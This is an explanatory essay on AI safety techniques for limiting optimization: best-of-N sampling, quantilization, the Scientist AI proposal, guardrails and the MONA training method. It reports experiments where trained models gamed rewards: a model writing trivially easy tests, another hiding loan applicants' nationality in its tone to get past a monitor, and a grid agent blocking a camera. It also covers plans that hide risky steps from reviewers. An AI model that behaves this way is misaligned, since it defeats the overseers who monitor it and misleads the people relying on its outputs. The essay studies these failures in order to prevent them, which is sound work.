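Researchers can use *best-of-N sampling* to measure the effect of ranking more candidates. A language model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring one. If the question has a known solution, researchers can compare the returned answer's score with whether it is correct.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They use school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Accuracy first rises with $N$ and then falls. They also test a correction that lowers the scores of unusual answers, because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

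| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, orderly solution to a problem about laundry first among 1,000 answers. The solution halved the wrong person's laundry and got the wrong result. The correction moved it down to 996th place.

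Yano and colleagues use a much larger collection, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. With one of the stronger reward models, raising $N$ from 32 to 8,192 increased overall accuracy from 33% to 39%. But accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the cases that the paper classes as reward hacking, where wrong answers get high scores. That label more or less implies a decline, so the second result shows how steep the fall can be but not how common it is.

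Yano and colleagues explain the rise and fall by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. When $N$ is small, the group with the higher average usually wins. When $N$ is large, the winner comes from the far end of one group's range, so the group with the larger spread has the advantage. If both groups have normal scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the best incorrect answer catches up at about

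$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates, provided that $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$.

The same could happen with a laboratory's protocols. Suppose sound protocols score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and flawed ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, because the predictor has less information about them. With about 3,000 candidates, the best of each kind scores around 6. Beyond that number, a wider search is more likely to return a flawed protocol.

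In about 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, incorrect answers had the lower average and the larger spread. Overall accuracy could still rise because $n^*$ is very large when the two spreads are nearly equal. The danger is greatest for hard questions. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that if the number of good candidates stays fixed, adding bad ones can only increase the chance that a bad one is chosen.

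These experiments rank single answers to exercises, and the answers don't have to be carried out in stages. The experiments therefore test the selection step but not the additional errors that a long plan introduces.

### Errors over many stages

A forecast for the fortieth stage depends on the forecasts for the 39 stages before it. Suppose a cell culture grows by a factor of 2.1 at every stage, but the predictor uses a factor of 2. After one stage, the culture has 5% more cells than predicted. After ten stages it has 63% more, and after forty it has seven times as many.

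Errors don't always compound like this. If a thermostat halves any temperature difference at each stage, and each stage adds 1 degree of error to the forecast, the total error stays below 2 degrees. Without the thermostat, it could reach 40 degrees after forty stages.

A similar limit applies when the predicted probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose that at each stage the predictor gives one of two results a probability of 0.60, and the true probability is 0.59. We could simulate the predicted and real experiments together so that their results differ only 1% of the time at each stage. Over $T$ stages, the two simulations would produce the same complete history with probability at least $0.99^T$, which is about 0.90 for ten stages and 0.67 for forty. So if the score is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history, its predicted average can be wrong by at most about 0.10 for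 ten stages and 0.33 for forty.

If the same 1% limit holds for every experiment and history, it covers all plans at once. The chosen plan can then be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error in any plan's score, as with Ng and Jordan's scenarios, and adding candidates doesn't raise this bound. But with forty stages, the bound still allows a loss of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

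Replanning helps because the laboratory can replace part of its forecast with a measurement. If it counts the cells after every stage, its forecast for the next stage is off by only 5%. A fixed plan to dilute the culture a thousandfold after stage 10 will leave 63% more cells than intended.

An adaptive plan can include the same correction, such as "after stage 10, count the cells and dilute the culture to one million". Replanning still equals the best complete plan when the predictor is wrong, because both calculations use the same mistaken probabilities. Replanning does better only if something changes along the way, for example if a scientist notices that the culture is growing faster than predicted and changes the factor to 2.1.

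### A plan with no suitable branch

An adaptive plan has an instruction for every result its author considered, but the instruction may be useless if the model behind it is wrong. The halving plan for the cable assumes the meter is never wrong. Suppose the fault is in segment 700, and the first test, at the middle joint, wrongly indicates that the fault is to the left. The technician then searches segments 1 to 512. The other nine tests all correctly point to the right, so the plan ends at segment 512.

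The technician can't tell from the plan that something is wrong. According to the model, a first answer of "left" followed by nine of "right" is just as likely as any of the other 1,023 sequences, and it means the fault is in segment 512. If each reading is wrong 2% of the time, the plan finds the right segment only 82% of the time, although its predicted success rate is 100%.

Replanning with the same predictor would also end at segment 512. But a technician who found nothing wrong with that segment could go back and repeat the first test. If the predictor had allowed for faulty readings, the selector could also have included this repeat test in the original plan, provided the plan had room for one or two more tests.

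If the technician had an eleventh test, they might use it to repeat the first one and get the opposite answer. The original model gives this result a probability of zero, so the plan's next instruction is arbitrary, as it was for the blank calibration sheet.

### Searching and sampling

A laboratory could also train a generative model on protocols by experienced scientists and sample a new protocol from it, instead of searching for the highest score. Researchers in AI alignment disagree about whether this differs in kind from searching for the best plan.

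Some argue that an unrestricted search will find plans that score well because of the scorer's errors. Suppose someone wants an essay praising a company. If a language model writes five essays and a sentiment classifier picks the most positive, the result will probably be readable. If a program instead searches every possible text of that length for the one the classifier scores highest, it may return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. On this view, a planner that can predict the consequences of its plans should also be able to predict the consequences of its search method, and so avoid a search likely to end in a useless plan.

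Those who see only a difference of degree point out that sampling can itself be the solution to a maximization problem. Let $M$ be the learned distribution over plans and $u$ the score. Suppose we look for the distribution $\Pi$ that has the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for departing from $M$:

$$\max_{\Pi}\; \sum_{\pi} \Pi(\pi)\, u(\pi) \;-\; \sum_{\pi} \Pi(\pi) \ln \frac{\Pi(\pi)}{M(\pi)}.$$

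The solution is to sample each plan with probability proportional to $M(\pi)\,e^{u(\pi)}$. Best-of-N sampling also combines the two ideas. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a Monte Carlo search for a high-scoring output.

The opposing side replies that this formula maximizes over distributions, while the selector maximizes over single plans. Adding a multiple of $\ln M(\pi)$ to each plan's score and picking the highest total doesn't give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that this rule still tends to settle on one fixed plan, and there is no limit to how much hidden harm that plan could do. The learned distribution may also be unreliable for long texts. The number of sensible continuations grows very quickly with length, so each has a tiny probability, and a repetitive text can be more probable than any of them.

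An example with two plans shows where each side is right. The first is familiar, with probability 0.999 under $M$ and a score of 1. The second is strange, with probability 0.001 and a score of 5, most of which is error.

| Method | Chance of the strange plan | Chance if both scores double |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from $M$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of 5 samples | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sample in proportion to $M e^{u}$ | 5% | 75% |
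| Best of 1,000 samples | 63% | 63% |
| Pick the highest score | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is much safer than searching for the maximum when selection is weak, but the difference shrinks as selection gets stronger. A laboratory with an easy task can stop at five samples. If good plans are rare under $M$, however, it needs strong selection to find one, and strong selection also finds rare plans that the predictor overrates.

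### Quantilization of whole plans

*Quantilization* lets users choose how strong the selection should be. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it for cases where a score leaves out something people care about. A quantilizer starts with a distribution $D$ that its users trust, such as the plans human experts would write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, with probabilities proportional to those in $D$.

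Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 protocols written by trusted scientists, all equally likely under $D$. One contains a mistake that would destroy equipment worth $100,000, but the score doesn't include damage. Choosing a protocol at random has an expected cost of $100. With $q = 0.1$, the laboratory picks at random from the 100 protocols with the highest scores. If the faulty one is among them, the expected cost is $1,000. If the laboratory always picks the highest-scoring protocol and that is the faulty one, it loses $100,000.

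Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind this result. A quantilizer never selects a plan with more than $1/q$ times its probability under $D$. If $c(\pi)$ is the hidden harm of a plan and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_{\pi} Q(\pi)\, c(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{\pi} D(\pi)\, c(\pi) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c],$$

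where $Q(\pi)$ is the probability that the quantilizer selects the plan. With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from $D$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit the cost in this way.

Quantilization also limits the optimizer's curse. If equally good plans are equally likely under $D$ and their predicted values have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the top tenth by predicted value are overestimated by about 1.75σ on average, however many plans there are.

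Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee when the candidates come from $D$. It can only return a plan that appears among the $N$ samples, so it selects each plan with at most $N$ times its probability under $D$. Ten samples therefore give the same limit as $q = 0.1$. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing samples from the trusted distribution and picking at random from the best of them.

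The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution having low expected harm. If one expert in ten would make a disastrous mistake, a tenfold increase in that risk could make disaster certain. The laboratory also has to be able to sample from $D$ accurately, and the predicted score must not leave out large benefits of some plans.

Carey shows that which method has the best guaranteed performance depends on the last assumption. If hidden effects can be very bad but only slightly good, quantilization does. If the possible harm is limited but the possible benefit isn't, either picking the highest-scoring plan or imitating $D$ has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

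Carey also tests quantilization on three simulated control tasks with misleading scores, treating whole policies as the options. In all three, quantilizers beat systems that maximized the misleading score. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

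The property that limits harm also limits benefits. If one expert plan in a million would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

### Quantilization at every stage

A laboratory can apply quantilization once to complete plans or separately to each step. With argmax, the two approaches give the same expected score, but with quantilization their risks can be very different.

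Suppose a procedure has five stages. At each stage, experts raise the pressure in a vessel 10% of the time, independently of earlier stages. Raising it always improves the score, but the vessel bursts if someone raises it at every stage. Experts therefore burst the vessel once in 100,000 procedures on average.

If the laboratory quantilizes complete plans with $q = 0.1$, it bursts the vessel at most once in 10,000 procedures. If it quantilizes each step with $q = 0.1$, it always raises the pressure, because raising it is the top tenth of what experts do at each stage. The vessel then bursts every time, 100,000 times as often as with the experts.

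This example reaches the limit for five stages. Each step can become at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the probability of a complete history contains one such factor for each stage. The probabilities of the results given the steps don't change. The probability of any complete history, and therefore the expected harm, can rise by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}.$$

For $q = 0.1$ and $T = 5$, the limit is 100,000, compared with 10 for complete plans.

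These figures are bounds, and the actual increase may be far smaller. If each high-pressure stage could break only its own disposable seal, quantilizing every step would increase the expected number of broken seals tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. If harmful steps tend to have low scores, quantilization can reduce the harm. The large factor arises when several steps are harmless individually but dangerous together. *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly warns about quantilizing each day of stock trading separately, because correlations between the days can multiply the harm.

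The difference arises partly because quantilizing every step selects much more strongly. In the pressure example, the laboratory always ends up with a plan that experts follow once in 100,000 procedures. A single choice among complete plans with $q = 0.00001$ would do the same and carry the same bound. When the laboratory chooses once, it sets the strength of selection for the whole procedure directly, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of stages.

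Choosing a complete plan this way doesn't always require listing all the plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to policies for fully observed problems with finitely many states, where the reward at each stage includes an unknown penalty. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so for these problems quantilizing a whole policy isn't fundamentally harder than finding the best one.

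## Whether a one-step experiment selector is a long-horizon planner

The Scientist AI proposal includes a selector much like the ones in earlier sections. It uses a predictor to score possible experiments and returns one for people to carry out. This is greedy selection if every candidate is a single measurement, but the same selector plans forty stages ahead if a candidate can be a forty-stage procedure and the score covers every stage.

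*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents. The paper describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system). Scientist AI should have intelligence but no goals, and its only action should be to answer questions. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another, the predictor, gives the probability of any answer to any question. The predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries.

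### How the experiment generator works

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system assigns probabilities to competing theories and proposes an informative experiment. People then run or simulate the experiment, and the result joins the data. Nobody could list every possible experiment, so the proposal is to train a neural network, the experiment generator, to sample them. The training uses imaginary experiments:

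1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate experiment $\xi$.
2. The system samples a theory $\theta$ that is relevant to the experiment, according to its current probabilities.
3. The system samples a result $y$, assuming that $\theta$ is true and that someone runs $\xi$.
4. The system computes the logarithm of $p(y \mid \theta, \xi) / p(y \mid \xi)$, which shows how much more likely the result is under this theory than on average.
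5. A second network, the information gain estimator, learns to predict this logarithm from the description of the experiment alone.
6. The generator learns to sample experiments with a probability that rises with their estimated gain.

Since the estimator receives only the experiment's description, its best prediction is the average logarithm over all theories and results, which is the expected information gain.

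In the two-assay example, suppose the two theories are that θ is 0 and that θ is 1, and the candidate is one run of assay A. If the system samples the theory that θ is 1, the reading will be 1 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 on average, so the logarithm of the ratio is 0.58 bits. The reading will be 0 with probability 1/4, and the logarithm is then −1 bit. The average is 0.19 bits, as in the greedy calculation. The calibration run C has a gain of 0 bits, so a generator that samples single runs in proportion to their gain will start with A or B and never with C.

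### When an experiment has many stages

The same recipe works if the candidate is a complete adaptive plan $\pi$ and the result is a complete history $h_T$. The system simulates the whole procedure, and the logarithm becomes a sum over the stages:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi)}{p(h_T \mid \pi)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \frac{p(y_t \mid \theta, h_{t-1}, \xi_t)}{p(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, \xi_t)}.$$

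The average of this sum is $I(\pi)$, the plan's total expected information gain. For the plan "run C, then run the reliable assay", every history that can occur is twice as likely under the true theory as on average, so the logarithm is always 1 bit. The generator can now start with C only because the candidates include longer procedures. It still makes one choice and uses the same predictor.

The generator samples plans, so it doesn't always return the best one. Bengio and colleagues would train it as a GFlowNet, a generative model that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. If it samples the 27 plans in the two-assay example in proportion to their information gain about θ, it returns the best plan only 9.5% of the time. The sampled plan gains 0.50 bits on average, compared with 0.39 for a plan picked uniformly at random. But the proposal requires only that a plan's probability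 rise with its gain. If the probability is proportional to the tenth power of the gain, the generator returns the best plan 98.8% of the time.

Long procedures also change which steps get credit. A single experiment gets credit only for what its own result reveals, whereas a step in a long procedure that obtains a better instrument, more money or more computing time gets credit through the later results it makes possible. The vehicle that moved left to qualify for a precise sensor is a harmless example, but a score that counts only information gives the same credit for stealing the sensor.

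Bengio and colleagues discuss the related danger that the system might plan to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding tampering from the scope of an experiment and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world where the experiment takes place.

The logarithm gives some protection. If a plan rigs a meter so that it always reads 1, every theory predicts a 1 and the plan gains nothing. A problem arises when a plan can change what the theories are about. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a cell culture will be alive on Friday, and the two answers are equally likely. Sterilizing the dish would remove all uncertainty without teaching the laboratory anything useful. In the recipe, half of the sampled theories would then have the culture alive in a sterilized dish, a contradiction that has no correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues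 want the system to reject contradictory queries, partly because it could otherwise give any answer without penalty.

Excluding tampering restricts the plan space, so it works only if someone or something can recognize tampering in the description of a plan. Recognizing it is much easier for one measurement than for a program that runs forty of them.

### Warnings and guarantees in the proposal

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any other goal. They say this could happen even though the system has no reward to maximize, partly because sampling high-probability plans may work much like maximizing one.

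For example, suppose people ask which plan a laboratory followed, given that it succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\pi \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\pi)\; p(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

Suppose laboratories follow a familiar plan 99.9% of the time and it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, while they follow a strange plan the other 0.1% of the time and it always succeeds. Given that an attempt succeeded, each plan has about half the probability of being the one used. An honest predictor with no goals, asked for a plan that succeeded, would therefore return the strange plan about half the time. As the task gets harder, the answer depends more on what works and less on what people usually do.

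Bengio and colleagues also worry about goals that are hard to reach within the safety rules, because a search for a plan that reaches the goal and follows the rules may end in a loophole. They describe how a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out each answer, and including the new observations in the next query. Their main remedy is a *guardrail*, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm and blocks an answer if the estimate is too high. They would use a guardrail to screen experiments. They also list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an AI agent less dangerous.

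Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. They require training to be *consequence-invariant*, so that it fits the predictor to a fixed set of data and never adjusts it because of what happened after people used its predictions. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. Their theorem is

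$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To prove it, they group predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share by in any group. After training, the share in each group is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the share across all groups.

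Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, harm requires a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors make all 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly in practice.

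This theorem is about a predictor that causes harm by giving wrong answers. A selector can choose a harmful forty-stage procedure even if every prediction it uses is correct, because information gain doesn't measure harm. The 2026 paper places any agency in the *scaffold*, the code that calls the predictor and determines how to use its answers. Bengio and colleagues require every selection in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, and they note that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

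They also respond to the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments and gather information. They answer that the scaffold or people can do this while the predictor stays honest. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its measure of success should be better predictions, not effects on the world.

A guardrail that checks answers one at a time can let through a dangerous series, even with an honest predictor. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1%, and each of forty answers raises its log-odds by 0.1, just under the guardrail's limit. One answer raises the probability to 1.1%, but all forty raise it to 36% if the increases add up. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole series as an extra condition that developers must check or assume, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. A selector that returns complete procedures makes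 this easier in one respect, because the guardrail can assess all forty stages as one candidate, but that assessment depends on a forecast forty stages long.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) calls the predictor's training signal "myopic", meaning that training rewards an accurate answer to the current query and nothing that happens afterward. The paper is a non-technical overview from LawZero, the organization developing the system. People could also call this property of the training single-step, but it doesn't limit the horizon of the questions. A predictor trained this way can still estimate what a forty-stage procedure would reveal.

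Fornasiere and colleagues emphasize that Scientist AI doesn't perform experiments itself. For a public version, they suggest allowing only factual questions and excluding any about how agents would behave. This would block questions about what an expert would do to reach a goal. But "how much would this procedure reveal?" is a factual question, and a user who asks it about thousands of procedures and keeps the best one has built a selector outside the system. The overview also proposes filtering out queries likely to cause significant harm, but the filter would have to catch each dangerous procedure individually.

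### Is a plan less dangerous than an agent?

Researchers disagree about what follows when an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, gives a plan as its answer. Some argue that choosing only once is no safeguard, because the candidate plans and the rule for scoring them still introduce long-range optimization.

When the equality between choosing once and choosing step by step holds, it supports this argument, because carrying out the best adaptive plan then does as well on average as reconsidering after every result. If the selector can't find such a plan, it loses some planning power but may still be dangerous. For example, a fixed list of steps can't react to results, but a list that raises the pressure at every stage still bursts the vessel.

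Others think a plan for people to read is much less worrying than a live feedback loop, in which the system receives each observation and returns the next action. People can review a plan before anything happens. If it says "if the operators cut the power, switch to the battery", they can delete that line or reject the plan. An agent in a live loop might work out the same response only after the power cut, when nobody has time to review it. A written plan also has no good response to events its author didn't foresee. This is usually a disadvantage, but it helps the operators if the plan is harmful and they do something unexpected to stop it.

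The equality proof doesn't conflict with this view, because it compares average scores, not whether people can inspect the plan. But the advantage depends on people being able to read the plan and actually reading it. A complete tree for forty stages is far too long to read, and the weights of a neural network are hard to interpret at any size. If users following the plan must send every result back to the selector, the plan contains the live loop. So does a robot control program that someone requests from an oracle and installs without reading, because the program reacts to the world thousands of times after the oracle has answered that one request.

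Defenders of oracles also argue that a predictor's answers aren't selected for their effects. An agent that wants a particular outcome adjusts its outputs to how people will react, even when they are trying to prevent that outcome. An oracle gives the answer that best meets a standard, such as truth, that doesn't depend on what people do next. On this view, acting on an oracle's answers doesn't turn it into an agent.

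This describes the predictor well, but not the selector. Which protocol will work best depends on who receives it, while what a protocol would reveal if the staff followed it carefully does not. For the staff who resent branching protocols, the selector would choose a fixed list instead of the calibration plan. It adapts its output to people's reactions even though every prediction behind it is honest.

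The selector can avoid this particular dependence by scoring each protocol as if the staff would follow it carefully. It would then recommend the calibration plan, which would fail with these staff. More generally, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions that assume the system's answer does not affect the world. This removes the incentive to manipulate the recipients, but the predictions may be wrong when the answer does affect the world.

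Even a plain forecast can affect what it predicts. If a bank run is more likely after someone predicts one, a high forecast and a low forecast may both be accurate. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between such forecasts by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. The scaffold is then selecting forecasts by their effects, but people can inspect how it does so.

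### MONA and the size of a step

Reading a plan is a weak safeguard if people can't tell why its steps are there. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. The score in Go measures exactly what the designers want, so a surprising move that raises the chance of winning is welcome. When the score is imperfect, a surprising plan may exploit an error in it.

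MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a training method that aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesirable series of actions, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this when it credits an early action with the rewards that arrive later. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

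$$a_t \in \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the current situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast, which must not depend on observing the action's results. The forecast replaces $V_{t+1}$, the term that greedy selection drops. A system trained with MONA can therefore learn long plans, but training encourages a preparatory step only if the overseer expects it to help.

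Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the settings have two steps and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model.

In the first step of a programming task, the model writes ten test cases for a problem and earns up to 1 point, depending on how valid and correct another language model considers them. In the second step, it writes a program and earns up to 1 point for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. With MONA, it earned a lower reward during training, but its programs did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The experimenters ran each method with ten random seeds. They had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because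 it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

The other task is to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrites the application, with a monitor penalizing any mention of nationality, and then decides using only the rewritten text. The experimenters constructed the data so that the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality, while MONA reached roughly the best score possible without it. The average monitor penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods, so it didn't reveal this difference.

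The experimenters then changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score with MONA didn't change. The ordinarily trained model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It credited a Welsh teacher with "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had very little money left over.

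The third setting is a simple grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every other step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects the first box. An agent that optimizes over a long horizon blocks the camera with one box so that it can push both boxes into the hole. An agent that optimizes one step at a time, with an accurate forecast from the overseer, pushes in one box, as intended. When the forecast is noisy, the agent needs a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still does well without blocking the camera.

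The forecast has to reflect whether a step seems good to the overseer, not how well it works. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rated each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the decision that followed. The training horizon was still one step, but the model quickly learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy.

The loan experiment is a warning about experiment generators that learn from simulated results. In Scientist AI, the estimated gain of a forty-stage procedure comes from simulating the results of every stage, not from a person's judgment that the stages make sense. A procedure can therefore get a high score for reasons that nobody understands. The comparison isn't exact, because the loan experiment rewarded decisions that used nationality, while information gain is something the laboratory wants, so the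 danger here comes from effects that the score leaves out.

MONA doesn't remove bad incentives within a step. In the programming task, for example, the model can pass its tests by writing a program that just lists the expected outputs. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this sometimes happened and that penalizing long programs helped prevent it. He argued that smaller steps give a system fewer ways to trick its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

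The MONA paper defines a step as ending when the system receives a reward or some other response that it could react to. If the model wrote its tests and its program in one message and received one reward for both, the whole task would be a single step. Writing easy tests would then raise the reward within that step, and MONA would not discourage it. A forty-stage protocol is also a single step if the selector sends it all at once. The protocol's branches depend on results, but during training the selector receives only one reward for the whole text.

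MONA also depends on the overseer's preferences. Filan pointed out that if the overseer rated easy and thorough tests equally, nothing in the first step would discourage the easy ones. Lindner agreed that his team hadn't tested a reward for correctness alone. He thought the language model that rated the tests also slightly preferred thorough ones, as a person would. Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer has to imagine where an action will lead and can be wrong. If an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, the overseer might imagine a bestseller without noticing that the finished book would be propaganda. The overseer's approval would then reward the start of a harmful long-range plan.

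Even when MONA works, it limits what a system can learn. If a system gets credit only for steps its overseer considers useful, learning something like AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Comparing practical limits

A laboratory that wants a less powerful planner can restrict the candidates, the score, the strength of selection or the way people carry out the result. The examples in earlier sections show roughly what the laboratory gives up with each restriction.

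| Limit | What it restricts | Planning power lost | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short procedures | How many stages one choice covers | None in the card game with three-stage plans and replanning; nearly all if the cards form a coded message | Many short procedures that add up to a long plan |
| No branching | Reactions to results | Half the information with two assays; about two thirds with the cable and ten tests; none with the scales | Long sequences that need no feedback |
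| No calls to a reasoner | New thinking during the procedure | None in Simon's trial; possibly most of it when results require new concepts | Any plan that fits in a table or an ordinary program |
| Immediate scoring | Credit for preparation | Half the information with two assays; 99% of the wins in the card game | Long procedures that count as one experiment |
| Sampling | The strength of selection | Half the information with two assays, if sampling is in proportion to the gain | Strong selection, if the probability rises steeply with the gain |
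| Human approval between stages | Whether the procedure continues | Mainly time, if people approve the useful steps | Steps that look harmless one at a time |

Several of these limits depend on what counts as a stage. "Pay a contractor to investigate for a year and read the final report" is one action followed by one observed result. It has no branches, and even a selector that scores only the next result would include everything in the report in the score. A limit on the number of stages therefore also needs a limit on what each stage may contain, such as its duration, its equipment and who or what carries it out. If the contractor is an AI agent, the procedure also calls a reasoner.

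Short procedures don't by themselves limit the planning horizon. A laboratory that chooses again after each procedure can still plan far ahead if its score includes the value of future procedures, as in one-step lookahead, although short procedures give people more chances to intervene.

Similarly, a selector that includes the chance of human approval in its score can favor protocols that hide risks from reviewers. Suppose one protocol would give 0.6 bits and has a 0.5 probability of approval because it openly includes a risky step. Another would give 0.5 bits and has a 0.9 probability of approval because it hides the same step. If the score includes the chance of approval, the protocols are worth 0.30 and 0.45 bits, and the selector picks the one that hides the step. If the selector scores both as though approval were certain, it picks the open one. Reviewers may still reject that protocol,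 but this score doesn't reward a plan for being more likely to get past them.

Reviewers who see only the next step also have the pressure vessel problem, where individually safe increases are unsafe together. They can reduce it by asking for the whole remaining procedure at every stage and comparing it with the version they previously approved. This takes more work, and for a large tree they would need a summary they trust.
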